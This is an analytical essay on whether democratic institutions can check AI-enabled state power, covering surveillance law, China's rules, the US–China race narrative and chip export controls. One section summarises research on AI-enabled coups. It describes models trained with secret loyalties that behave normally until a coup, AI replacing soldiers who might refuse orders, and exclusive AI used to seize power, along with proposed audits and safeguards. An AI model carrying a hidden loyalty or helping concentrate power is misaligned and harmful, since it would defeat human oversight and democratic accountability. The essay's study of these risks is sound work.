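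In March 2025, weeks after the first bans in the EU's AI Act took effect, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is not among the serious crimes for which the act permits live face recognition, so using it on the marchers would have been unlawful. The government could still argue that comparing photographs afterwards did not count as live identification. A very large crowd marched in Budapest that June, and police later said they would take no action against those who attended. The marchers' numbers probably protected them more than the AI Act did. The act relies on national authorities for much of its enforcement, so it is weakest where a government controls them.

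### Secret searches of communications

Bridges and Williams could bring their cases against the police because they knew what had happened to them. Intelligence agencies work in secret, so their actions are much harder to expose. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without an individual warrant. The collection also captures messages to and from Americans, and the FBI can search the database for an American's name or email address.

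A special court approves the programme's rules each year, usually without hearing from anyone under surveillance. In an opinion made public in May 2023, the court said the FBI had improperly searched the data more than 278,000 times, including for information about people arrested at racial justice protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The FBI tightened its procedures after the secret court and the Justice Department's auditors found abuse. Its reported searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in the year to November 2023. The first figure is a poor baseline, because more than half of those searches concerned a single set of foreign cyberattacks, but the decline is still large. But when Congress renewed the programme in April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant for most such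 searches failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie.

Ordinary courts have struggled to hear challenges to government surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. The government had assured the court that criminal defendants would be able to challenge the programme, since prosecutors would notify them when using evidence from it. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been doing so.

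Prosecutors gave Agron Hasbajrami, whom the FBI had arrested in 2011, such a notice about the surveillance in 2014, after he had pleaded guilty. In a ruling made public in January 2025, more than 13 years after his arrest, a federal judge found that warrantless searches for his communications had violated the Constitution, but still allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

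The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Snowden exposed in 2013, ended more decisively. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified information, concluded that the law did not authorise the programme. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the next month. Congress acted within two years of the leak, but Snowden had to leave the country.

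The government has since weakened the board that was meant to oversee it. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member and without the quorum it needed for most of its formal work. Two of them sued, and a district judge found their removal unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July. The board could examine classified surveillance programmes that most journalists and plaintiffs cannot see. Without it, the public depends more on leaks and on the agencies' own reports.

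The data purchases that ACLU and CDT criticise also show how a practice can continue after a court rules against a similar one. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone-location records from a phone company. Agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers, which collect it from apps, and have concluded that *Carpenter* does not apply to purchases. Congress could settle the question with a short statute.

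### What voters can do about it

AI was an issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, the first national elections after the dispute with Anthropic. Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and voters in China have no equivalent power. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and could narrow the definition of a supply-chain risk, require warrants for searches and purchases of Americans' data, or limit surveillance and autonomous weapons by law. It could also summon officials to explain how they use AI.

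Elections, however, are a blunt way to control a surveillance programme. Each person has one vote to express views on prices, immigration, abortion and much else, so few results can be read as instructions about data brokers. Voters also cannot punish officials for surveillance they don't know about. The president can veto a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. The tied vote in 2024 showed that both parties are divided on surveillance. A better test of this check than the election will be whether the new Congress passes specific limits and makes agencies report on them.

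### Who is bound by China's rules

China regulates face recognition in more detail than the United States does at the national level. Under rules that took effect in June 2025, an organisation must have a specific purpose and sufficient need before it uses the technology. If it relies on consent, it must obtain that consent separately, and it generally may not make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work. Hotels may not put face recognition cameras in guest rooms. An organisation that stores the face data of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

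Chinese citizens can enforce some of these protections against companies in court. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a safari park in Hangzhou that had begun requiring annual pass holders to scan their faces. The court ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him 1,038 yuan, about $160. The case became famous, and in 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that made it easier to bring similar civil suits.

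The rules constrain the state much less. They allow cameras in public places if necessary for public security, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped write the 2025 rules. China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) covers government bodies, but they don't need consent to carry out their legal duties, and they don't have to notify people if doing so would impede their work. These laws therefore do little to restrain a police force that defines tracking activists as public security. Unlike Guo, who could challenge a safari park, a Uyghur detainee has no realistic way to challenge the police database in Xinjiang before a judge independent of the Party.

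Some laws in democracies are also stricter with companies than with the state. Illinois has one of America's strongest biometric privacy laws, which lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent, but it exempts state and local government. Clearview AI, which built a search engine from billions of photographs taken from the internet, settled a lawsuit under that law in 2022. It agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide, but could continue to sell to police outside Illinois.

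Unlike China, democracies also have rules and court cases that bind the police. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, the AI Act limits police across the EU, and Bridges won his case against a police force. These protections are uneven, and Americans' rights depend heavily on where they live. Still, democracies and China differ most in whether people can sue the police and win, and that difference matters most for political repression.

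### Whether the checks will last

All this evidence is about checks that existed when governments depended more on people. Even before AI reduces that dependence, the checks can weaken, as they did in the United States in 2025, when V-Dem stopped classifying it as a liberal democracy. The decline was mostly in media freedom and congressional oversight, and the press and Congress are the institutions that expose abuses and turn court rulings into lasting law.

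The rating runs through the end of 2025, so it does not reflect the Anthropic case or the midterms. Lin's ruling suggests that some courts remained willing to resist the executive in 2026, and the score might recover if the new Congress investigates the executive more. But anyone who argues that the United States should lead because of its institutional checks has reason to care about this decline at least as much as about China's progress in chips.

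Secrecy would weaken institutional checks even if the institutions kept working well. AI companies use their most advanced models internally before they release them, and armed forces classify much of what they do. A court cannot review a system that nobody outside the project knows about. AI also makes surveillance easier to keep secret, because a government needs fewer people to run it, which leaves fewer who might talk to a journalist.

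### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) share Amodei's worry about AI replacing people who might refuse orders, and apply it to coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, they argue that AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and that whether the AI obeyed would depend on whoever had trained or controlled it.

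South Korea is a recent example of how refusal can protect a democracy. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back from using force. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had got into the building, enough to hold a vote, and they unanimously demanded an end to martial law. Yoon gave way before morning. The constitution gave the lawmakers the right to overrule him, but they could use it only because soldiers did not stop them. The result might have been different if Yoon had sent obedient machines instead of soldiers.

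Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways AI could make it easier to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that were openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the government and army later adopted, and the models would behave normally until the coup. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks, persuasion or weapons design, and use it before others could respond. These routes could combine, for example if a president with loyal AI systems had the help of a company's chief executive.

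The argument bears on all four parts of the defenders' claim. Fewer people would know about an abuse, so exposure would be less likely. Judges could still rule against the government, but they rely on officials to carry out their orders. After Lin's injunction, officials at agencies across the government had to stop enforcing a presidential order. If AI agents had been running those agencies' purchasing, compliance would have depended on whether the agents' instructions put a court order above the president's.

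This also weakens one reply from supporters of a democratic lead in AI, that courts and elections would survive in a democracy even after rulers no longer needed human enforcers. These institutions might still exist but no longer restrain the government. Democracies would still start in a better position than closed autocracies, where a small group already holds power, but that advantage would shrink unless democracies changed how they use AI.

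There are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is close. Power depends on buildings, roads and weapons as well as information, and people still guard most of them. Current AI agents make mistakes that would do serious damage to a conspiracy. If several companies and parts of government had comparable systems, a would-be dictator would also face opponents with their own AI. Davidson and colleagues' scenario depends on AI more capable than today's, and nobody can yet reliably estimate its probability.

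However, a ruler might need to automate only the few units whose refusal would matter, such as those that guard the legislature, control communications or count votes. Rivals' AI would offer protection only if the gap in capability stayed small, and that gap could grow quickly if one project's AI began to speed up its own development. A gradual takeover could also look like an effort to improve efficiency. Replacing officials with AI might save money and break no law at each step, even as it steadily reduced the number of people able to refuse an order.

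Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards intended to build something like refusal into AI and to spread control over it. Developers would train AI systems not to help with coups, publish the rules their models follow, and let outside auditors look for secret loyalties. They would also share their most powerful capabilities with several institutions, so that no small group had sole access. Governments would require these measures, buy AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that military AI obeys the law instead of an individual leader. Legislatures could also forbid the full automation of units that might be used against the public.

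Each measure has difficulties. An AI system that must refuse illegal orders has to judge what is illegal, perhaps within seconds and with false information from the person giving the order. If it refuses too readily, it could fail soldiers in a legitimate operation. Giving more institutions access to powerful AI makes a coup harder but also makes theft and misuse easier. A government planning to abuse its power is the least likely to adopt rules against that abuse, which is a reason to pass them while no one knows which party would next benefit from not having them.

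The D.C. Circuit's decision could make such safeguards harder to introduce in the United States. If a supplier's motive is irrelevant, one whose military model refused certain orders might count as a supply-chain risk, even if it designed the model that way to protect the constitution. Congress could prevent this by passing a law that specifies which orders a military system must refuse. The department could not then treat those refusals as a defect, and companies would not have to decide which ones to include.

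In his complaint about Anthropic, Michael also raised a fair concern that the department would depend on a "black box" with "hidden biases or backdoors". A secret loyalty would fit that description. The department and outside cloud providers already test each Claude model before the military uses it, but they do so by giving it requests and checking its answers, which might not reveal a loyalty that appears only in rare situations. Auditors would need access to the training process as well as the finished model. They would also have to be independent of both the company and the president, since the model might be loyal to either.

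## Whether talk of a race with China has shaped policy

Congress could write such safeguards into law, but opponents of AI rules often reply that regulation would slow American companies and help China. Critics of the frame say that the race is largely an American invention and that belief in it has already changed government policy. The evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence is fairly good, but it is harder to show that talk of a race has changed policy, because politicians who mention China usually have other reasons for their decisions too.

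### What China is trying to build

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Stephen Cave warned about race rhetoric in 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to use it to gain lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

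Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, set out their evidence in an article for The Wire China. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close, and think today's methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national goal. Through the AI+ Initiative, they encourage companies throughout the economy to adopt AI so that China depends less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project.

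In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 Transformer article, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors adds that the plan for the AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all spread gradually through many industries. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an American reader could think a plan for widely useful software was a plan to build superhuman machines. The government also has not tried to bring the country's compute under central control, which a serious state project would require.

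Published plans are weak evidence about whether China has a secret crash programme. The lack of central control over compute is better evidence that it does not, because such a programme would need a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips, and the companies that lost them would notice.

Some evidence points the other way. American alarm began in 2017 with an actual Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's armed forces buy commercial AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. This evidence shows that Beijing considers AI strategically important, but not that it is aiming for superintelligence,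 since a government that wanted better factories and drones would also support its AI industry and protect its experts.

Spending is harder to interpret. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its share sale, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Transformer takes such gaps as a sign that Chinese labs are not racing the way American labs are. But in a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. Low spending may therefore reflect labs' inability to buy chips rather than a lack of ambition.

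The United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced either. How China used any new chips would help to show whether it has lacked the ambition to race or only the means. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account would look much weaker if Beijing steered most of them to one or two labs working on AGI, and stronger if they went to companies across the economy.

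Official language changed slightly in March 2026, when the government promised in its new Five-Year Plan to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This commitment is cautious but goes further than the AI+ Initiative. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Writing a year later, they still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI, and some of its companies want AGI, but its government does not appear to have organised a race to superintelligence.

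### How the story could become true

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. This is an example of the trust dilemma, in which each side races because it expects the other to.

The direct evidence for such an effect is thin. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for a conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting remarked that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's comment, but it suggests that American talk of a race could help create one by weakening the Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution, well before it changed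 any budget.

The new wording in the Five-Year Plan came eight months after the Action Plan, but Chinese leaders had other reasons to take more interest in AGI, including DeepSeek's success and the rapid progress of American models. A Chinese budget or internal directive that cited the race with America as a reason for a larger AGI programme would be much better evidence than this timing. In 2017, a Chinese plan for economic leadership set off the American debate, which shows that alarm can start on either side.

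### How people use the argument in Washington

American companies began using the race with China to ask for money and lighter rules long before ChatGPT. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as face recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, and invoked it in support of every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data.

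The argument that America must beat China can support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips so that China falls behind. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Biden administration tried to beat China by restricting its supply of chips, while the Trump administration has increasingly tried to do so by persuading other countries to use American products. Fear of losing to China can't by itself explain why one of these policies prevailed over the other.

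The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, complained in 2023 that opponents of antitrust and privacy laws were invoking the race with China. In September 2021, twelve former national security officials warned leaders of the House of Representatives that antitrust bills could cede American leadership in technology to China. A Senate committee approved the main Senate bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the full chamber never voted on it. The companies had also lobbied heavily against the bill, and some Democrats feared it would make harmful content harder to remove. A broad privacy bill stalled in 2022, largely over whether it should override stronger state laws. These cases show that people used the argument about China, but not that it decided the outcome.

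Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for similar arguments in six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, 13 of whom had current or past ties to the technology industry, according to Leach's list. Leach grouped statements from the testimony by theme and found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests.

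The head of Deep Media warned senators not to copy China's state-driven regulation, though he agreed that something needed to be done. An Nvidia executive wanted to balance security concerns against preserving the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens democracy and open societies.

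Leach gives examples of AI nationalism but no counts, so it is unclear how often it came up in the hearings. The study also does not compare the testimony with what senators did afterwards. In September 2023 the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced AI to get a licence from an independent body. Congress did not adopt the idea, but two of the senators who heard the most testimony had still favoured strict rules.

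In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the wider pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows innovation significantly, and that moving faster makes a country safer overall.

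Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained through deregulation might soon disappear. Research on environmental rules has generally found small effects on competitiveness. And weaker oversight would make it easier for hostile states and terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The evidence from environmental rules is the least convincing, because a car maker can spend years adapting to an emissions standard, while an AI company could lose its lead if delayed by a few months.

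Most of this is about whether the Regulation Sacrifice is wise, not how much deregulation it has caused. Abiri's most prominent American example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it, and Arbel and Tokson quote advertisements that made the same claim. But in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The argument may have helped an extreme proposal pass the House, but it failed almost completely in the Senate.

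### Decisions it may have changed

The best evidence that talk of a race has shaped policy comes from the Biden administration's restrictions on chip sales. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned about China's progress and urged tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The first sweeping controls followed in October 2022. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, a small group of officials from the same policy circles did much of the work. One was Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials said in private that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. Private explanations are better evidence of motives than speeches, though these officials were still talking to reporters.

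But the officials may not have been thinking of superintelligence. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea of racing to build it had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy, which still aimed mainly at a general technological advantage over China. A government could restrict chips to gain that advantage without believing that AI would soon surpass people.

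In military policy, officials have linked the race directly to accepting more risk. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the integration of AI into various military systems, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson quote this as an example of race thinking making officials less cautious. The quote shows how he justified the order, but he might have wanted faster adoption anyway, since AI could save the armed forces time and money even without a rival.

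In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find software flaws, officials drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the scheme. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China and everyone else.

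Other people had given him different reasons. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him to object, as had Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies develop advanced models. According to a Politico account that Kahn cites, Sacks feared that voluntary testing would amount to licensing in practice and slow the release of new models, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Sacks also believes that regulation would make the United States fall behind China, so his objections to licensing are hard to separate from his fear of China. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports a more mundane explanation from some sources, that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

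The revised order that Trump signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source said that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. Axios describes the earlier version as stricter, while Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* calls the two drafts nearly identical. They share the same basic scheme, but the second could delay a company much less.

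At most, the race argument delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the review by 60 days. Its effect may have been smaller, because the changes match Sacks's objections to licensing and delay more closely than they match Trump's remark about China. Notes of the calls would help to show whether Sacks, Musk or Zuckerberg persuaded Trump by talking about China, or whether he had already decided and mentioned China only to reporters, as a convenient explanation. If they did persuade him that way, the argument changed the decision, even if their own motives were commercial.

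In at least one case, the argument about a race with China came after the decision it was used to defend. Trump promised to undo Biden's AI safety rules before DeepSeek's R1 model existed, so R1 could not have caused the decision. He revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1, and Sacks then cited the model as evidence that Trump had been right.

### Rules and delays despite the rhetoric

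Warnings about China have not reliably prevented regulation, since states have passed many AI laws. In 2024 opponents of California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models, set up a website with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without considering whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and New York's governor signed a safety law similar to SB 53 the same month.

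The warnings may still have weakened these laws. To find out, one could compare successive drafts of each bill with the letters and testimony legislators received between drafts. A provision that disappeared soon after companies warned about China, with no other objection on record, would be good evidence of an effect.

American companies also hurry because they compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the only real race to AGI is among these companies. Even if every Chinese lab closed, OpenAI would still not want Google to release a better model first. Ending talk of a race with China would therefore remove an excuse for carelessness, but probably not the main commercial pressure behind it.

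In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by about six weeks. Anthropic has argued for democratic leadership in AI more explicitly than its competitors, so the decision is evidence that the frame doesn't always make a company race. But the delay is too short to show what Anthropic would do if caution seriously conflicted with keeping the lead over China.

### Beating China and defending democracy

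Talk of a race can appeal to democracy, as in Altman's and Amodei's essays, or simply to national advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI also uses the race to oppose copyright restrictions on training data, which have little to do with democratic institutions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent appealed to national advantage more directly in a post that Transformer quotes. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", which would include democracies such as Britain and Japan.

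National security concerns and ideological competition have often reinforced each other. Paul Triolo recalls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that in 2021 and 2022 American concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to China, as an "authoritarian" state that might misuse AI and gain a strategic advantage by reaching AGI first. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks, similarly concludes that the narrative comes largely from officials and analysts who see AI as vital to both national security and ideological competition. It is hard to tell from a policy that serves both aims, such as denying chips to China's armed forces, which one matters more.

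It is easier to tell them apart when they lead to different policies:

| Situation | If the aim is to beat China | If the aim is to defend democracy |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly autocracy wants advanced chips | Sell them, provided China cannot get them | Sell them only with limits on repression, if at all |
| China becomes a democracy but remains a military rival | Keep most restrictions | Relax many of them |
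| An American agency wants AI for mass surveillance at home | No objection, unless it slows progress | Forbid it |

Fear of losing its technological lead prompted the United States to restrict trade with Japan in the 1980s, even though Japan was a democracy and a military ally. Japanese chipmakers were overtaking American ones, and in 1986 Washington pressed Tokyo into an agreement on semiconductor trade. The next year President Reagan accused Japan of breaking the agreement and imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods. But these measures were much milder than today's chip controls, and the United States never tried to hold back Japan's whole computer industry. The difference may be due partly to China's political system and partly to China being a potential military enemy, which Japan was not.

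Unlike an ordinary poll, a survey experiment could separate these influences on public opinion. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, found in May 2026 that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. It did not report how the answers would change if people first read about China. In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned Americans to read different messages about an AI arms race with China, including a nationalist one and a warning about the risk of war. They did not test whether an appeal to democracy worked differently from an appeal to American advantage, and no published experiment on AI seems to have done so since.

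Such an experiment would need at least four groups. Each would read that a foreign country, either China or a democratic ally such as Japan, was catching up in AI, and that the United States must stay ahead to protect either its own power or democracy. Everyone would then answer the same questions about safety testing, chip sales and a treaty to slow development. If support for testing fell equally in both groups that read about China, the rival would matter more than the appeal to democracy. If it fell further among people who read that democracy was at stake, the frame would have an effect of its own. The experiment would be more informative with legislators' staff as participants, since the public does not draft bills or negotiate treaties.

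## Who is shut out of AI cooperation, and on what grounds

The United States has decided to sell advanced AI chips to a friendly autocracy. Such decisions are a better test than officials' statements about democracy of the charge that the frame is a pretext for excluding rivals. If regime type determined access, democracies would get it and autocracies would not, whatever their relations with Washington. If security risk determined access, governments would ask whether a country might use the technology against them or pass it to someone who would. If alliance determined access, friendly countries would get better terms than others that posed equally little risk.

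China's exclusion fits all of these explanations, because the country is an autocracy and a military rival, and is not an ally. Cases where an autocracy is included or a democracy is excluded are more informative.

| Case | Date | Who is in | Who is out or restricted | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | 28 countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the EU | Russia | All leading AI powers should take part |
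| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Nine countries, including Singapore and Kenya, and the EU | China | Joint scientific work on testing AI |
| Biden's country tiers for chips | January 2025, repealed in May | 18 close partners | Arms-embargoed countries barred; most others capped | National security |
| Anthropic's ownership ban | September 2025 | Customers in most other countries, including Gulf monarchies | Companies majority-owned from China and other restricted regions | National security and democratic interests |
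| Gulf chip and data-centre deals | May 2025 to July 2026 | UAE, Saudi Arabia | China, through conditions against passing chips on | Help against Iran, trade, investment, spread of American technology |
| US chip export controls | October 2022, widened in November 2026 | Most allies, and American companies in many other places | China and other arms-embargoed countries; licences for five more | Military use and diversion to China |
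| China's rare-earth controls | 2025 | Buyers with Chinese licences | The US and other importers | National security; in practice, a response to US tariffs |
| China's draft AI export controls | October 2026 | Foreign users of apps and open-source models | Foreign buyers of 23 technologies, unless licensed | Partly to prevent misuse |

### Chip controls

The United States imposed its first sweeping export controls in October 2022 to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces. A year later it began requiring licences for sales to more than 40 other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because buyers there might pass the chips on to China.

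In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them at all, and everyone else faced caps. All 18 were democracies, but the middle tier included Switzerland, a liberal democracy, and Poland, a NATO member, alongside Saudi Arabia. Being a democracy may have been necessary for the best terms, but neither that nor a military alliance was enough. When the Trump administration scrapped the rule, an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised it to keep some form of tiers but to treat India, Israel and Poland better. The analysis called all three major partners, although V-Dem rates India an electoral autocracy.

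The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres anywhere now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. This addresses the remote-access gap that Anthropic complained about in May. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a risk that chips will be diverted to China.

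Brazil is a democracy and Singapore is not, so regime type cannot explain that list. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt in all five countries. A Brazilian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American company in the same city can receive without one, as long as the supplier reports the transaction. In announcing the rule, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), cited national security and the need to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and did not mention democracy.

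Even China is not entirely excluded. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips there in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved Nvidia's more capable H200, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) reports that approvals continued in November. Taking a share of the revenue does not make China more democratic or its armed forces less dangerous. Chhabra, whose company argues hardest for democratic leadership, urged the Senate in December 2025 to resist sales of H200-class chips, but the administration allowed them.

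### The Gulf monarchies

In May 2025, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. That November, the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42, an Emirati company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Officials argued that if America refused to sell, the Gulf states would buy from China.

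In July 2026 Washington went further and let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, buy advanced chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports the Commerce Department's reasons. The US and the UAE had worked together for decades against Iran and its proxies, and the UAE had played a key role in advancing American interests during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The UAE was also the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and had over $1 trillion invested in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the decision as a reward.

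None of these reasons concerns how the UAE governs its people. The UAE was a closed autocracy both when Washington began requiring licences in 2023 and when it lifted the requirement, so regime type cannot explain the change. The UAE's usefulness against Iran and its willingness to keep American chips away from China are better explanations.

The democratic rationale seems to have played no role under Trump, since officials didn't invoke it. Under Biden, it gave way to an interest in distancing G42, an autocracy's leading AI company, from China. The administration had convened a Summit for Democracy, but in April 2024 it supported Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 on that condition, after G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment.

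A defender could reply that democracies have often worked with autocracies against a more dangerous one, as they did with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. If China would otherwise supply the Gulf, selling American chips there might serve democracy in the long run. But a government with that aim would also want to limit what its partner did with the chips. The current security conditions guard against diversion without protecting Emirati dissidents. Washington could probably ask for more, because the Gulf states have invested heavily in Nvidia's technology. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) calls this a huge bet. The coalition Amodei proposed in June 2026 would require members to reject AI-powered repression.

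### Safety forums and Anthropic's ban

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from some of its own politicians. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. China signed the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier AI, as did Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Britain did not invite Russia, which was then in the second year of its invasion of Ukraine. A country's AI capability mattered more than its regime type in deciding whom to invite, and its hostility may have mattered too.

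On the second day, however, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on plans to test new models before release, and China was not among them. British ministers had explained that some sessions were for like-minded countries. Singapore took part, so a country did not strictly have to be a democracy to count as like-minded.

A similar group formed the international network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test AI models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, when China had no single national institute, though it announced a counterpart three months later. Regime type explains membership better here than in the other cases, because most members are democracies. Still, Singapore's membership suggests that trust and technical skill could make up for a lack of democracy. Security concerns could also explain China's absence, since methods for testing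 whether a model can help build weapons may reveal how to make it better at doing so.

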